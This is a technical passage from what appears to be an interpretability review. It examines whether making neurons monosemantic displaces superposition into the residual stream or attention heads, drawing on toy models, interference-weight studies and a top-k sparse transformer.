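Since the second layer is linear and has no bias, the network's output is the sum of the contributions of the negative-bias and positive-bias neurons. Jermyn and colleagues examined these contributions separately by feeding in one feature at a time and varying its strength.

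The monosemantic part outputs nothing until the feature's strength reaches about 0.4. Above that, its output rises quickly but stays a little below the true value, because the signal might still be interference. Each ReLU neuron can bend the output line only once, so features with two neurons get a second bend, at about 0.8, which lets the output follow the true value more closely when the feature is strong.

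The band's contribution rises almost linearly from near zero, with a slope between 0.09 and 0.16 depending on the feature. At strength 0.3, where the monosemantic neurons are silent, the band outputs roughly 0.03 to 0.05. This helps because, under squared error, the best guess is the feature's average value given the evidence. A faint signal usually comes from interference, but occasionally the feature is present, so the best guess is slightly above zero.

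To see how 65 neurons do this for 512 features, write $B_1$ for the rows of $L_1$ that feed the band, $B_2$ for the columns of $L_2$ that read from it, and $c$ for its biases. As long as the neurons stay above zero, the ReLU has no effect and the band outputs

$$B_2(B_1 P f + c) = M f + B_2 c, \qquad M = B_2 B_1 P.$$

Because everything passes through 64 numbers, $M$ has a rank of at most 64 and cannot be the 512 × 512 identity matrix, which would reconstruct every feature perfectly. Jermyn and colleagues found that the singular values of $M$, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks independent directions, were all either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03. The band therefore passes on a 64-dimensional subspace of the feature space at nearly its original size and discards the rest, which makes $M$ a low-rank approximation of the identity.

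The slopes fit this description. If $M$ is a projection of rank 64, its diagonal entries add up to 64, so the average slope is 64/512 = 0.125, near the middle of the measured range. Under the same assumption, a feature at full strength also shifts each of the other 511 outputs up or down by about 0.015. These small errors are interference, and through them the band mixes every feature with every other.

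The positive biases keep the band's neurons above zero, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy model with an unneeded ReLU. A neuron with a positive bias fires even when no feature is present, which partly explains why these neurons respond to most features. The biases would also add a constant to the output, but the second layer nearly cancels it, leaving less than 0.005.

Jermyn and colleagues could explain why the band has about as many neurons as there are inputs, but not why it always has slightly more. The cancellation may explain the extra neurons. For the constant to vanish, $B_2$ must send the nonzero vector $c$ to zero, which uses up one dimension. Passing on 64 independent numbers while cancelling the biases therefore takes at least 65 neurons. By the same argument, there should be 33 neurons for 32 inputs, which matches their count, and 129 for 128 inputs, where they counted 130.

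The band makes up only 6% of the neurons, so it barely affects a count of monosemantic neurons, but it contributes to the output for every feature. The superposition it contains was already present in the input, and the band passes it on. This is not displacement, because every neuron started with the same negative bias, so no part of the layer was exempt. Unsteered networks with the same loss also often had far more mixed neurons, while steering left fewer, concentrated in one group that serves a single function.

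It is unclear whether language models would develop such a band. In the toy network, the input can reach the output only through the neurons, and the band works much like a direct connection. In a transformer, the residual stream already carries the input past each MLP layer, so the band may be unnecessary. Jermyn and colleagues traced the band's function only for the feature decoder, and they did not report how much the loss would rise without the band.

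The monosemantic neurons also respond to other features more than their scores suggest, because the score comes from testing one feature at a time. Suppose a neuron reads along its own feature's direction. In 64 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/8 in magnitude, so the other features present add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The noise alone exceeds the threshold of 0.4 on about 2% of inputs, while the feature itself exceeds that strength on only about 1%. By this rough estimate, a neuron with a perfect score fires more often without its feature than with it, though usually weakly.

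### Mixed neurons when only one can fire

Bricken and colleagues began with a similar hope for language models. They thought a model without superposition might predict much worse but would still be valuable for research. They tried several ways of making activations sparser during training, the most extreme of which allowed only one neuron to be active at a time.

This eliminates superposition among those neurons. A layer in superposition distinguishes features by patterns of activity across several neurons, which can't occur when only one neuron is active. Individual neurons still responded to several features. Bricken and colleagues give no losses or interpretability scores for these models, but explain the result with a toy example.

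Suppose each example contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and that feature determines the next token. The model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Training minimizes cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.

If the neuron fires only on A, then whenever it fires, the model predicts A's token with certainty and the loss is zero. When the neuron doesn't fire, the model's best prediction gives B, C and D a probability of one third each, for a loss of $\ln 3$. This happens three-quarters of the time, so the average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$.

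If the neuron fires on both A and B, two possibilities remain whether or not it fires, so the loss is always $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This mixed neuron gives a lower loss than a monosemantic one, even though the model can no longer distinguish A from B.

### Why the choice of loss matters

Cross-entropy measures how uncertain the model remains about the next token. Without the neuron, the uncertainty is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A neuron that fires a quarter of the time removes 0.56, and one that fires half the time removes 0.69, the most that any on/off signal can. A neuron for one rare feature is off for nearly every input, so it removes little uncertainty. Making it respond to more features removes more, until it fires about half the time.

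In this example, the loss is the same whichever features share the neuron, so nothing favours pairs that a person would find related. In real text, combining features that lead to similar next tokens would raise the loss less, because confusing them would affect the model's predictions less. Such features might still look unrelated to someone reading the inputs.

Now suppose the model trains on squared error instead, comparing its four predicted probabilities with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. If the neuron fires only on A, the error is zero on A and $(\tfrac23)^2 + 2(\tfrac13)^2 = \tfrac23$ on each of the other three tokens, for an average of ½. If it fires on A and B, the error is $2(\tfrac12)^2 = \tfrac12$ on every token, so the two neurons are equally good.

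If the neuron's states sort $n$ equally common features into groups, a group of $m$ features has an average squared error of $1 - 1/m$. Weighting each group by its share $m/n$ and adding gives $(n - G)/n$, where $G$ is the number of groups. Only the number of groups matters, so a group of one and a group of three tie with two pairs on squared error. The cross-entropy is the sum of $\tfrac{m}{n}\ln m$ over the groups, which for a fixed $G$ is lowest when the groups are the same size.

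If the features are not equally common, the clean neuron can give a lower squared error while the mixed one still gives a lower cross-entropy. The table compares the original example with a version in which A is 1.5 times as common as each of the other features.

| Frequencies | Loss | Fires on A | Fires on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| All equal | Squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
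| A more common | Cross-entropy | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| A more common | Squared error | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Cross-entropy does not always favour mixing, however. When A accounts for more than 40% of examples, the neuron that fires only on A also has the lower cross-entropy, but few features of language are that common.

Jermyn and colleagues trained their networks on squared error, so their finding that neurons can be made more monosemantic without increasing the loss doesn't automatically apply to language models, which train on cross-entropy. This difference also helps explain why Bricken and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations instead of predicting tokens and therefore train on squared error, so the argument against monosemantic neurons doesn't apply to the features they learn.

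### Polysemanticity without superposition

The neuron shared by A and B does not count as superposition under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt. By that definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still read each of them back to a stated accuracy. No decoder can do that here, because A and B produce exactly the same activation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the word more broadly. It describes a layer of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, and counts this as a form of superposition even though no other neuron helps to represent either feature.

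The narrower definition is more useful for finding displaced features because it separates features that a layer still holds from distinctions it has lost. In the feature decoder, the 65 mixed neurons retain nearly all the information in the input, so a suitable decoder could recover the individual features from them. If a neuron fires identically for A and B, a decoder can tell from its activation that one of them is present, but not which.

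An auditor who finds mixed neurons therefore still needs to test whether the layer's activations distinguish the features that share a neuron before concluding that superposition has been displaced. Running a sparse autoencoder is not enough because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, such methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Moreover, the mixed neurons in the one-hot models were in the constrained layer itself. Those models may also have had more superposition elsewhere, such as in the residual stream, but Bricken and colleagues report no comparison that would show it.

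### Would a wider network be enough?

Bricken and colleagues concluded that the architectural approach was "more fundamentally non-viable" than they had expected. They believed that a model trained on cross-entropy will generally represent many features ambiguously rather than a few cleanly, even when sparsity rules out superposition.

The example depends on a shortage of neurons, though. With three neurons, of which at most one fires, the model can use one each for A, B and C and leave all three silent for D. The loss is then zero, and combining any two features would raise it. When there are enough neurons, cross-entropy favours neurons that each represent a single feature.

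This supports the view, tentatively offered by Jermyn and colleagues a year earlier, that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. (Adam Jermyn is an author of both papers.) When they varied the width of the feature decoder, wider networks had more monosemantic neurons. With 256 to 512 neurons, steered networks did slightly worse than unsteered ones, but they did better once there were more neurons than features.

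Even in the toy model, a wide layer was not enough to keep neurons monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues also kept the number of neurons at 1,024 while making the features more common. Monosemantic neurons became rarer once about 16 features were present at a time, and almost none were left at about 128, twice the number of inputs. Wider layers also require more computation. The researchers tried to reduce it by removing connections at random, but these sparse networks performed worse than dense ones using the same amount of computation.

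For language models, it isn't clear how many neurons would be enough to give each feature its own. When Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64 text, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. If features keep dividing like this, a network may never have a neuron for each. But a neuron that combines three kinds of base64 is still easy to understand, so a network could be readable without being fully monosemantic.

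Allowing only one active neuron also makes the shortage much worse. A passage can be in French, about law and inside quotation marks at once. If only one neuron can fire, each combination of features needs its own neuron, and 20 independent yes-or-no features have about a million combinations. A network that allows several neurons to fire can represent the features separately. The one-hot models' failure is therefore weak evidence against less extreme designs. Korznikov and colleagues reported highly interpretable neurons in their 2026 model, where several can fire at once.

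*Understanding AI from the Inside* is also more optimistic than Bricken and colleagues. It argues that superposition is not inevitable and results from architectures that permit it. This does not answer Bricken and colleagues' objection that neurons can stay mixed after superposition has gone. A more direct test would be to train networks with cross-entropy loss on data with known features, allow several neurons to fire at once, and increase the width. If a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, the share of active neurons that mix unrelated features should fall towards zero.

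## The residual stream as a shared channel between clean neurons

Suppose a network has enough neurons that each one represents a single feature. The neurons must still send their outputs through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. When neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$, it adds the vector $a_i v_i$ to the stream, and later layers receive only the sum of these vectors. Because there are more neurons than dimensions, the $v_i$ can't all be perpendicular, no matter how selectively each neuron responds to its input.

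### How much the output vectors must overlap

For $N$ vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, with $N > d$, the Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |v_i \cdot v_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}.$$

Shi and colleagues' proof uses the $N \times N$ matrix of dot products. Each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, so the eigenvalues add up to $N$. At most $d$ of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least $N^2/d$. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum. Subtracting the $N$ ones on the diagonal leaves at least $N(N-d)/d$, spread over the $N(N-1)$ off-diagonal entries. The average squared overlap is therefore at least $(N-d)/(d(N-1))$, and the largest overlap is at least the square root of that average.

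The 2026 model of Korznikov and colleagues has 8,192 neurons writing to 256 dimensions. For these sizes, the bound is $\sqrt{7936/(256 \times 8191)} \approx 0.06$, a figure calculated here rather than reported by Korznikov and colleagues. By the same proof, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap is at least 0.06. Random directions come close to this minimum, with a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{256} = 0.0625$, though the closest of their 33.5 million pairs would overlap by about a third.

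An overlap of 0.06 is small, but contributions from several neurons add up. Suppose eight neurons fire at strength 1 on each token, and a later neuron detects one target neuron by reading along the target's output vector. When the target is silent, the eight active neurons produce interference with a typical size of $\sqrt{8} \times 0.06 \approx 0.17$. If the later neuron responds only above 0.7, it will detect about 97% of the real signals and respond wrongly on about 3 tokens in 100,000. Since the target fires on only about 1 token in 1,000, roughly 3% of the later neuron's responses will be false.

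Without the threshold, the reading would be much less accurate. Shi and colleagues show that if the $N$ features are uncorrelated and equally variable, any linear readout leaves at least a fraction $(N-d)/N$ of their variance unexplained, which here is 97%. So the stream can carry signals between thousands of clean neurons only because few of them fire at once and the neurons that read from it can ignore small inputs.

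The bound shows that the output vectors overlap, but not that the overlap is harmful. Two neurons that both make the word "doctor" more likely can harmlessly write nearly the same vector. Overlap between neurons that never fire on the same token may also be harmless if later layers don't need to distinguish them.

### Virtual weights and interference weights

Virtual weights, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in their 2021 framework, measure how strongly an early neuron affects a later one. We can use them to see what the overlap does to the computation. If the early neuron writes along $v_i$ and the later neuron reads along $u_j$, the virtual weight between them is $u_j \cdot v_i$. Ignoring normalization, the later neuron's input rises by this amount when the early neuron's activation rises by 1.

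Two layers of 8,192 neurons have about 67 million virtual weights between them. The network builds these from only 4.2 million numbers, the entries of the matrices that write to the residual stream and read from it, so it can't set each virtual weight independently.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose three clean neurons write to a two-dimensional stream in directions 120° apart, and three later neurons should each copy one of them. If each later neuron reads along the direction of the neuron it copies, the virtual weights are

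$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The task requires the three 1s but not the six entries of −½, and training can't remove one of those six without changing others. For example, if the first later neuron's reading direction rotates by 30° so that it no longer picks up the second early neuron, its weight from the third early neuron changes from −0.5 to −0.87.

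Unwanted connections of this kind are called interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies them by reinterpreting the toy model $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. The model is usually treated as a way of storing features, but it can also represent a set of copying circuits that pass through a narrow residual stream, with virtual weights $U = W^\top W$. The paper uses 100 features and 20 dimensions, so $U$ has 10,000 entries, but the task needs only the 100 on the diagonal.

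Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and the value it would have if the network could set every connection freely. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The second is easier to apply to a trained model because nobody knows what the model's ideal weights would be.

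They also trained a second copy of the toy model from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This makes sense if interference depends on which directions happen to be close together.

In that model, one could find the interference by looking for small weights. Olah and colleagues then built a harder version, in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and each output depends on several inputs. The useful weights and the interference weights in this version overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. They present this work as preliminary, comparable to results shared at a lab meeting.

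### Interference in a trained language model

In the 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for these weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text and code. The model has 1,024 MLP neurons and 2.9 million parameters. They left out normalization so that each path through it would multiply out exactly.

The MLP neurons were too mixed to serve as units of analysis. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, a model that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a large set of rarely active features. They then calculated all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, the transcoder's 4,096 features and the model's outputs.

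Some of these features were still polysemantic, but tokens and outputs need no interpretation. The large weight from "IN" to "utions", a token that never follows "IN", connects two clean units, so a badly chosen feature can't be the cause.

Such weights are tolerable because the model adds up the scores from several paths. When it completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", each of its three main paths ranks a different token first: " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token, "ely" for the attention path and "ATION" for the MLP path. "E" still has the highest total because all three give it a fairly high score.

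Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. A weight's effectiveness is roughly how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a weight $w$ from a unit with activation $s$ to an output token with predicted probability $p$, they estimate it as

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, p(1-p)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the text. If the output is practically impossible whenever the unit is active, $p$ is close to zero, and even a large weight has little effect. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness.

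The size of a weight did not reliably indicate either property. For one feature that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights went to Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective or harmful. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights went to pieces of Chinese characters and were very helpful.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average and 13% had no effect. The rest were harmful on average, though many had effects too close to zero to be sure. In total, the helpful weights lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. These totals come from removing weights one at a time, so they don't measure the gain from removing all the harmful ones together. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and most harmful weights were moderately effective.

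Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the model's loss of 3.38 nats by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing 99%, which left about as many weights as the original model has parameters, made predictions much worse. Even the 85% cut leaves about 50 million connections to interpret in a one-layer model.

This is the best available evidence that clean units can have misleading connections, but attributing those connections to the narrow stream is partly an inference. Turner and colleagues argue that a weight like the one to "utions" would have no reason to be large if training could set it directly. That is persuasive for this example, but the loss was still falling when training stopped, so training may not yet have corrected some of the other harmful weights. Training the same model with a wider stream would show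 how many of them depend on the stream being narrow.

### A toy model that seemed to compute in superposition

Overlap in the stream can also mislead researchers about what the neurons are doing. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a toy model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. It takes 100 inputs, and on any one example most are zero and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. For each input $x_i$, the network must output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$.

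A fixed random matrix $E$ gives each input its own unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the network reads the corresponding output along that vector. The stream can carry $x_i$ from input to output, but the 50-neuron MLP layer has to add the ReLU part.

The obvious solution is to give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the other 50. When an ignored input is active, the average squared error is $\tfrac12\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = \tfrac16$, so the average over all 100 is $\tfrac1{12} \approx 0.083$. The trained network reached about 0.06 and handled all the inputs about equally well. This resembled computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, but Braun and colleagues called it "compressed computation" because they suspected that the solution did not depend on sparse inputs in the way superposition should.

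Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the stream. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of both papers.) With the MLP layer's weights written in terms of the inputs and outputs, the network computes

$$E^\top E\,x + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

If the 100 vectors were perpendicular, $E^\top E$ would be the identity matrix and the stream would carry $x$ perfectly. Because the vectors are random, they overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03. To reach the target, the MLP layer must therefore supply

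$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - E^\top E.$$

The mixing matrix $M$ adds a little of every other input to each target, so the MLP layer in effect also has to correct the interference in the stream.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain MLP on this combined target, with no residual stream, and got the same results as Braun and colleagues. This let them change $M$ alone. When they set it to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. When they replaced it with random numbers, the advantage returned, and a symmetric random matrix matched the original results almost exactly. As they made the entries of $M$ larger, the loss fell until their typical size reached about 0.03, then rose.

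The mixing might still only have helped training find a solution that would also work without it. To check, they trained a network with mixing and then continued training it on targets without mixing. The loss immediately went back to that of the obvious solution.

A simpler linear problem suggests why an extra task can lower the loss. Suppose 50 linear neurons must approximate $(cI + M)x$, where $M$ is symmetric and $c$ is a positive constant. They can reproduce 50 directions and must drop the rest. Without $M$, every direction matters equally, so they lose half of the target. Adding $M$ gives a direction with eigenvalue $m$ a strength of $c + m$, so the neurons can lose less by keeping the strong directions and dropping the weak ones, where $m$ is negative. If $M$ is too large, $c + m$ becomes strongly negative in some of the dropped directions and the loss rises again.

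The trained weights fit this account, since the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors of $M$ with positive eigenvalues. But the real network has ReLUs, and Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out how it functions. Weights they constructed from $M$ alone also beat the obvious solution for a range of mixing strengths, but never did as well as the trained weights. The 0.083 baseline is not quite fair when $M$ is present, because it assumes targets without mixing.

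*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later showed that a 50-neuron layer can compute 100 functions in superposition. The experiment removed the residual connection, so the residual stream could not contribute. Training on squared error produced the obvious solution, which ignores half the functions. Training on the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes more heavily, produced a network that computed all 100 about equally well. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. The solution that ignores half the functions did about 28 times worse on the fourth-power loss.

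Both the original network and this one spread each input over several neurons, so someone who looked only at the neurons could easily have given both the same explanation. An intervention on the residual stream distinguished them. Removing the stream's interference eliminated the advantage in one network, while the other had no stream. Neurons that look mixed in a designed network may therefore be correcting overlap in the stream, which is worth checking before concluding that they hold features in superposition.

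The original stream also had more than enough dimensions, with 1,000 for 100 inputs. The overlap arose only because Braun and colleagues had fixed the directions at random. Interference alone does not show that a component represents more features than it has dimensions.

### Ordinary streams are crowded too

None of these experiments shows that making neurons monosemantic moves superposition into the residual stream. Turner and colleagues studied an ordinary transformer, and a network designed to be monosemantic may have no more superposition in its residual stream than an ordinary one.

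The Welch bound doesn't settle the question either. In the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, the ordinary model with the same loss has 1,024 neurons per layer, which gives a bound of 0.054, compared with 0.062 for the sparse model. This small difference is weak evidence about displacement, because each ordinary neuron probably mixes several features and nobody knows how many features the ordinary model's stream carries. The sparse design could even reduce interference, because few of its neurons write to the stream at once.

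No published work appears to compare how many features overlap in the streams of a designed network and an ordinary network with the same loss. The SoLU experiments of Brown and colleagues measured how well one model's stream could replace another's, but not how much features overlapped in each. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports less overlap in networks that divide their work among specialized parts than in ordinary networks with comparable loss, but those were toy autoencoders trained on synthetic data. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) has the closest result in language models: the stream's activations became sparser as more of the network's connections were removed. If anything, this is evidence against superposition moving into the stream, but features can still overlap when activations are sparser.

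## Top-k sparse MLPs with unrestricted attention

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues limits how many neurons can fire in each MLP layer but keeps the rest of an ordinary transformer, including its attention heads, unchanged. If this limit pushes mixed features out of the neurons, they could move into attention, among other places.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

The model has five layers, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and eight attention heads per layer. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and computes

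$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)),$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations for each token and sets the others to exactly zero. In the main model $K$ is 8, so the layer's output is a sum of eight vectors, one from each active neuron. A neuron that responds weakly to many things rarely makes the top eight, which pushes neurons to specialize.

Korznikov and colleagues trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They varied the width and the limit to get 35 models, with MLP layers between 1 and 64 times as wide as the residual stream and with 8, 16, 32, 64 or any number of neurons active. For a layer $M$ times as wide as the stream, the final loss roughly follows

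$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}.$$

By this law, a wider layer can make up for a stricter limit. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide, because the ratio of the exponents is about 0.4 and $8^{0.4} \approx 2.3$.

The ordinary model with the same loss as the main model has 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse design needed eight times the width. If all 1,024 ordinary neurons count as active, the law predicts that going down to 8 takes $128^{0.4} \approx 7$ times the width. The law is only a rough guide, though. It predicts a loss of about 1.44 for the main model, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the increase in loss that the law predicts from using $K = 8$ instead of 64.

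The extra width takes a lot of compute, since the layer has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight. It may also reduce displacement, because a layer with eight times as many neurons can give many more features their own neuron.

But extra neurons only partly reduce the need for superposition, because they don't change how many neurons can fire at once. If k = 8 and ten features would be useful on some token, the layer must drop two or combine some, unless another part of the network handles them.

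### How readable are the neurons?

Korznikov and colleagues scored a sample of 100 neurons from each model. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 new passages by whether the neuron fired on them. The neuron fired on ten of these passages and did not fire on the other ten. Its score is the share sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

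| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | No limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Most of the gain comes from the limit on active neurons. Widening the ordinary model from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons adds 0.06, and imposing the limit at that width adds another 0.20. The resulting model sorts 13% of passages wrongly, compared with about 40% for the model of equal loss.

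The score is less informative about weak activations, because the ten active passages were sampled in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired. Korznikov and colleagues also published examples at several strengths for 20 randomly chosen neurons. Many stay on topic even when they fire weakly. A neuron for the moral at the end of a story, which peaks on phrases like "learned a hard lesson", still fires on "learned that" at a tenth of its peak. But another neuron, which peaks on the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful:", also fires at a tenth of its peak on "it" in "Lily didn't like it". One neuron is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the low-level mixing seen in SoLU may persist here too.

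### Compressing the clean layer

Korznikov and colleagues then mixed the features on purpose. They distilled the sparse MLP layer in the middle of the model into an ordinary layer, training the ordinary layer to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. It had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse layer. Its outputs matched the sparse layer's fairly closely, with a normalized squared error of 0.078.

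The teacher's neurons are a known list of what went into the student. For each teacher neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the student's activations over the tokens on which that neuron fired, then scaled the averages to sum to 1. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of each teacher neuron's total. Conversely, about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of a student neuron's content. The two figures are consistent, since there are eight teacher neurons for every student neuron and $20 \times 8 = 160$.

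The four largest contributors to one student neuron have nothing obvious in common. One fires on "own" and promotes words for body parts, and another fires on "they" and promotes verbs. The third fires on "together" and promotes "again" or "in", and the fourth fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time.

The figure of 150 may be too high, because it counts neurons that fire together rather than neurons that cause each other to fire. Eight teacher neurons are active on each token, so a student neuron that responds to one of them also appears to respond somewhat to the other seven. The same problem affects the finding that teacher neurons which often fire together share more student neurons. These teacher neurons are active on many of the same tokens, so their averages would look alike anyway.

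Comparing the weights gives more convincing evidence. If a student neuron combines its teacher neurons, its weights should resemble a weighted average of theirs. The cosine similarity between the student neuron's weights and that average was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the pairs were shuffled.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had listed an experiment of this kind as an open problem. The experiment shows that a layer as narrow as the one in the equal-loss model can do approximately the same computation by mixing features. It doesn't show that superposition moves to another part of the network, because the mixing appears in the layer that lost the neurons.

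### What the constraint leaves free

The limit on active neurons does not apply to attention or the residual stream, and Korznikov and colleagues did not measure mixing in either. Their scores, the distillation, and a test of how well various tools recover neurons all concern MLP neurons. The only comparison available for the residual stream is the bound from the previous section, which forces about as much overlap between output vectors in the sparse model as in the ordinary one.

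Their circuits also leave out attention. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. When the researchers kept 11 selected neurons and set every other MLP neuron to zero, the model retained 95% of that probability. Of the 16 prompts they tested, 15 needed no more than 50 neurons to retain 95%, with a median of 12.

The attention heads stayed active throughout these tests. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", keeping only three of the model's 40,960 MLP neurons preserved 96% of the probability of "mirror". Yet removing only those three also preserved about 90%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways. Some of those pathways may run through other neurons, but attention could account for much of the prediction. Switching off every MLP neuron would show how well the model predicts with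 attention and its embeddings alone.

A small circuit of readable neurons is therefore compatible with heavily mixed attention heads.

### How a feature spreads across attention heads

In an attention head, the QK (query-key) circuit determines which tokens the head reads, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines what it copies from them. An attentional feature combines one rule for choosing tokens with one rule for what to copy. In induction, for example, a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Attention is in superposition when a layer implements more of these features than it has heads by spreading them across several heads.

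The toy model by Jermyn, Olah and Conerly, which put several attention patterns into fewer heads, makes this concrete. It starts with five attentional features. Feature $f$ has an attention pattern $A_f$ and a matrix $O_f$ that determines what it copies. The model has only two heads, and a pair of numbers $m_f$ gives the strength of feature $f$ in each. Each head uses the weighted sum of the five patterns and the weighted sum of the five matrices. If $X$ holds the token vectors as rows, the two heads together output

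$$\sum_{f,g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\, A_f X O_g.$$

The terms with $f = g$ are the five features the task requires. In the other terms, the model reads the tokens that one feature selected but copies what a different feature was meant to copy. The size of this interference depends on the dot product $m_f \cdot m_g$, as it does for features that share neurons. If the five pairs of numbers formed a regular pentagon, like the one in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, neighbouring features would have a dot product of 0.31 and the others −0.81. A ReLU after the heads can remove some of the negative errors.

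Anthropic found that superposition tended to appear only when the OV matrices were sparse. That makes sense, because dense matrices would make the unwanted terms large on nearly every input. The toy heads can have negative attention weights, unlike those in a real transformer, where the softmax produces only positive ones.

An earlier toy model shows how easily researchers can misjudge whether a task requires superposition in attention heads. As *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains, Anthropic had trained a model on patterns in which different current words attend to the same earlier word. Since the OV circuit receives only the earlier word, one head can't select the right prediction, so superposition seemed necessary. Anthropic later realized that two heads, one that copies the word and one that suppresses it, could do the task.

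A head with several unrelated functions isn't necessarily in superposition either. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three behaviours. It links the pieces of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". It also attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. The head's internal activations form a separate cluster for each behaviour.

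A neuron adds to the stream along a single direction, so if it has three meanings, later layers need other information to tell them apart. A head can write in many directions. In the Sparse Transformer, the usual division of 256 dimensions among eight heads would give each head 32. Later layers may be able to distinguish this head's three functions from its output alone, though Luger and colleagues haven't established whether they can. Counting heads with several functions would therefore be a poor measure of displaced superposition.

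Conversely, a head that seems to have several jobs may have only one. The same model uses another head to answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and track speakers in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has the general job of finding content that the model has marked as relevant and copying it.

### Evidence from ordinary models

The best evidence that features spread across heads comes from fitting simpler models to real attention layers. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained what they call multi-token transcoders on an 18-layer transformer. Each transcoder learns 100,000 features that together approximate one attention layer. A feature activates on one token, and a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns carries it to other tokens.

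They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well. Its features also looked worse and more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. Some disadvantage is expected because the first version can do everything the second can, but the size of the gap is hard to explain if most attentional features belong to a single head. The researchers described this result as a moderate update towards superposition and asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

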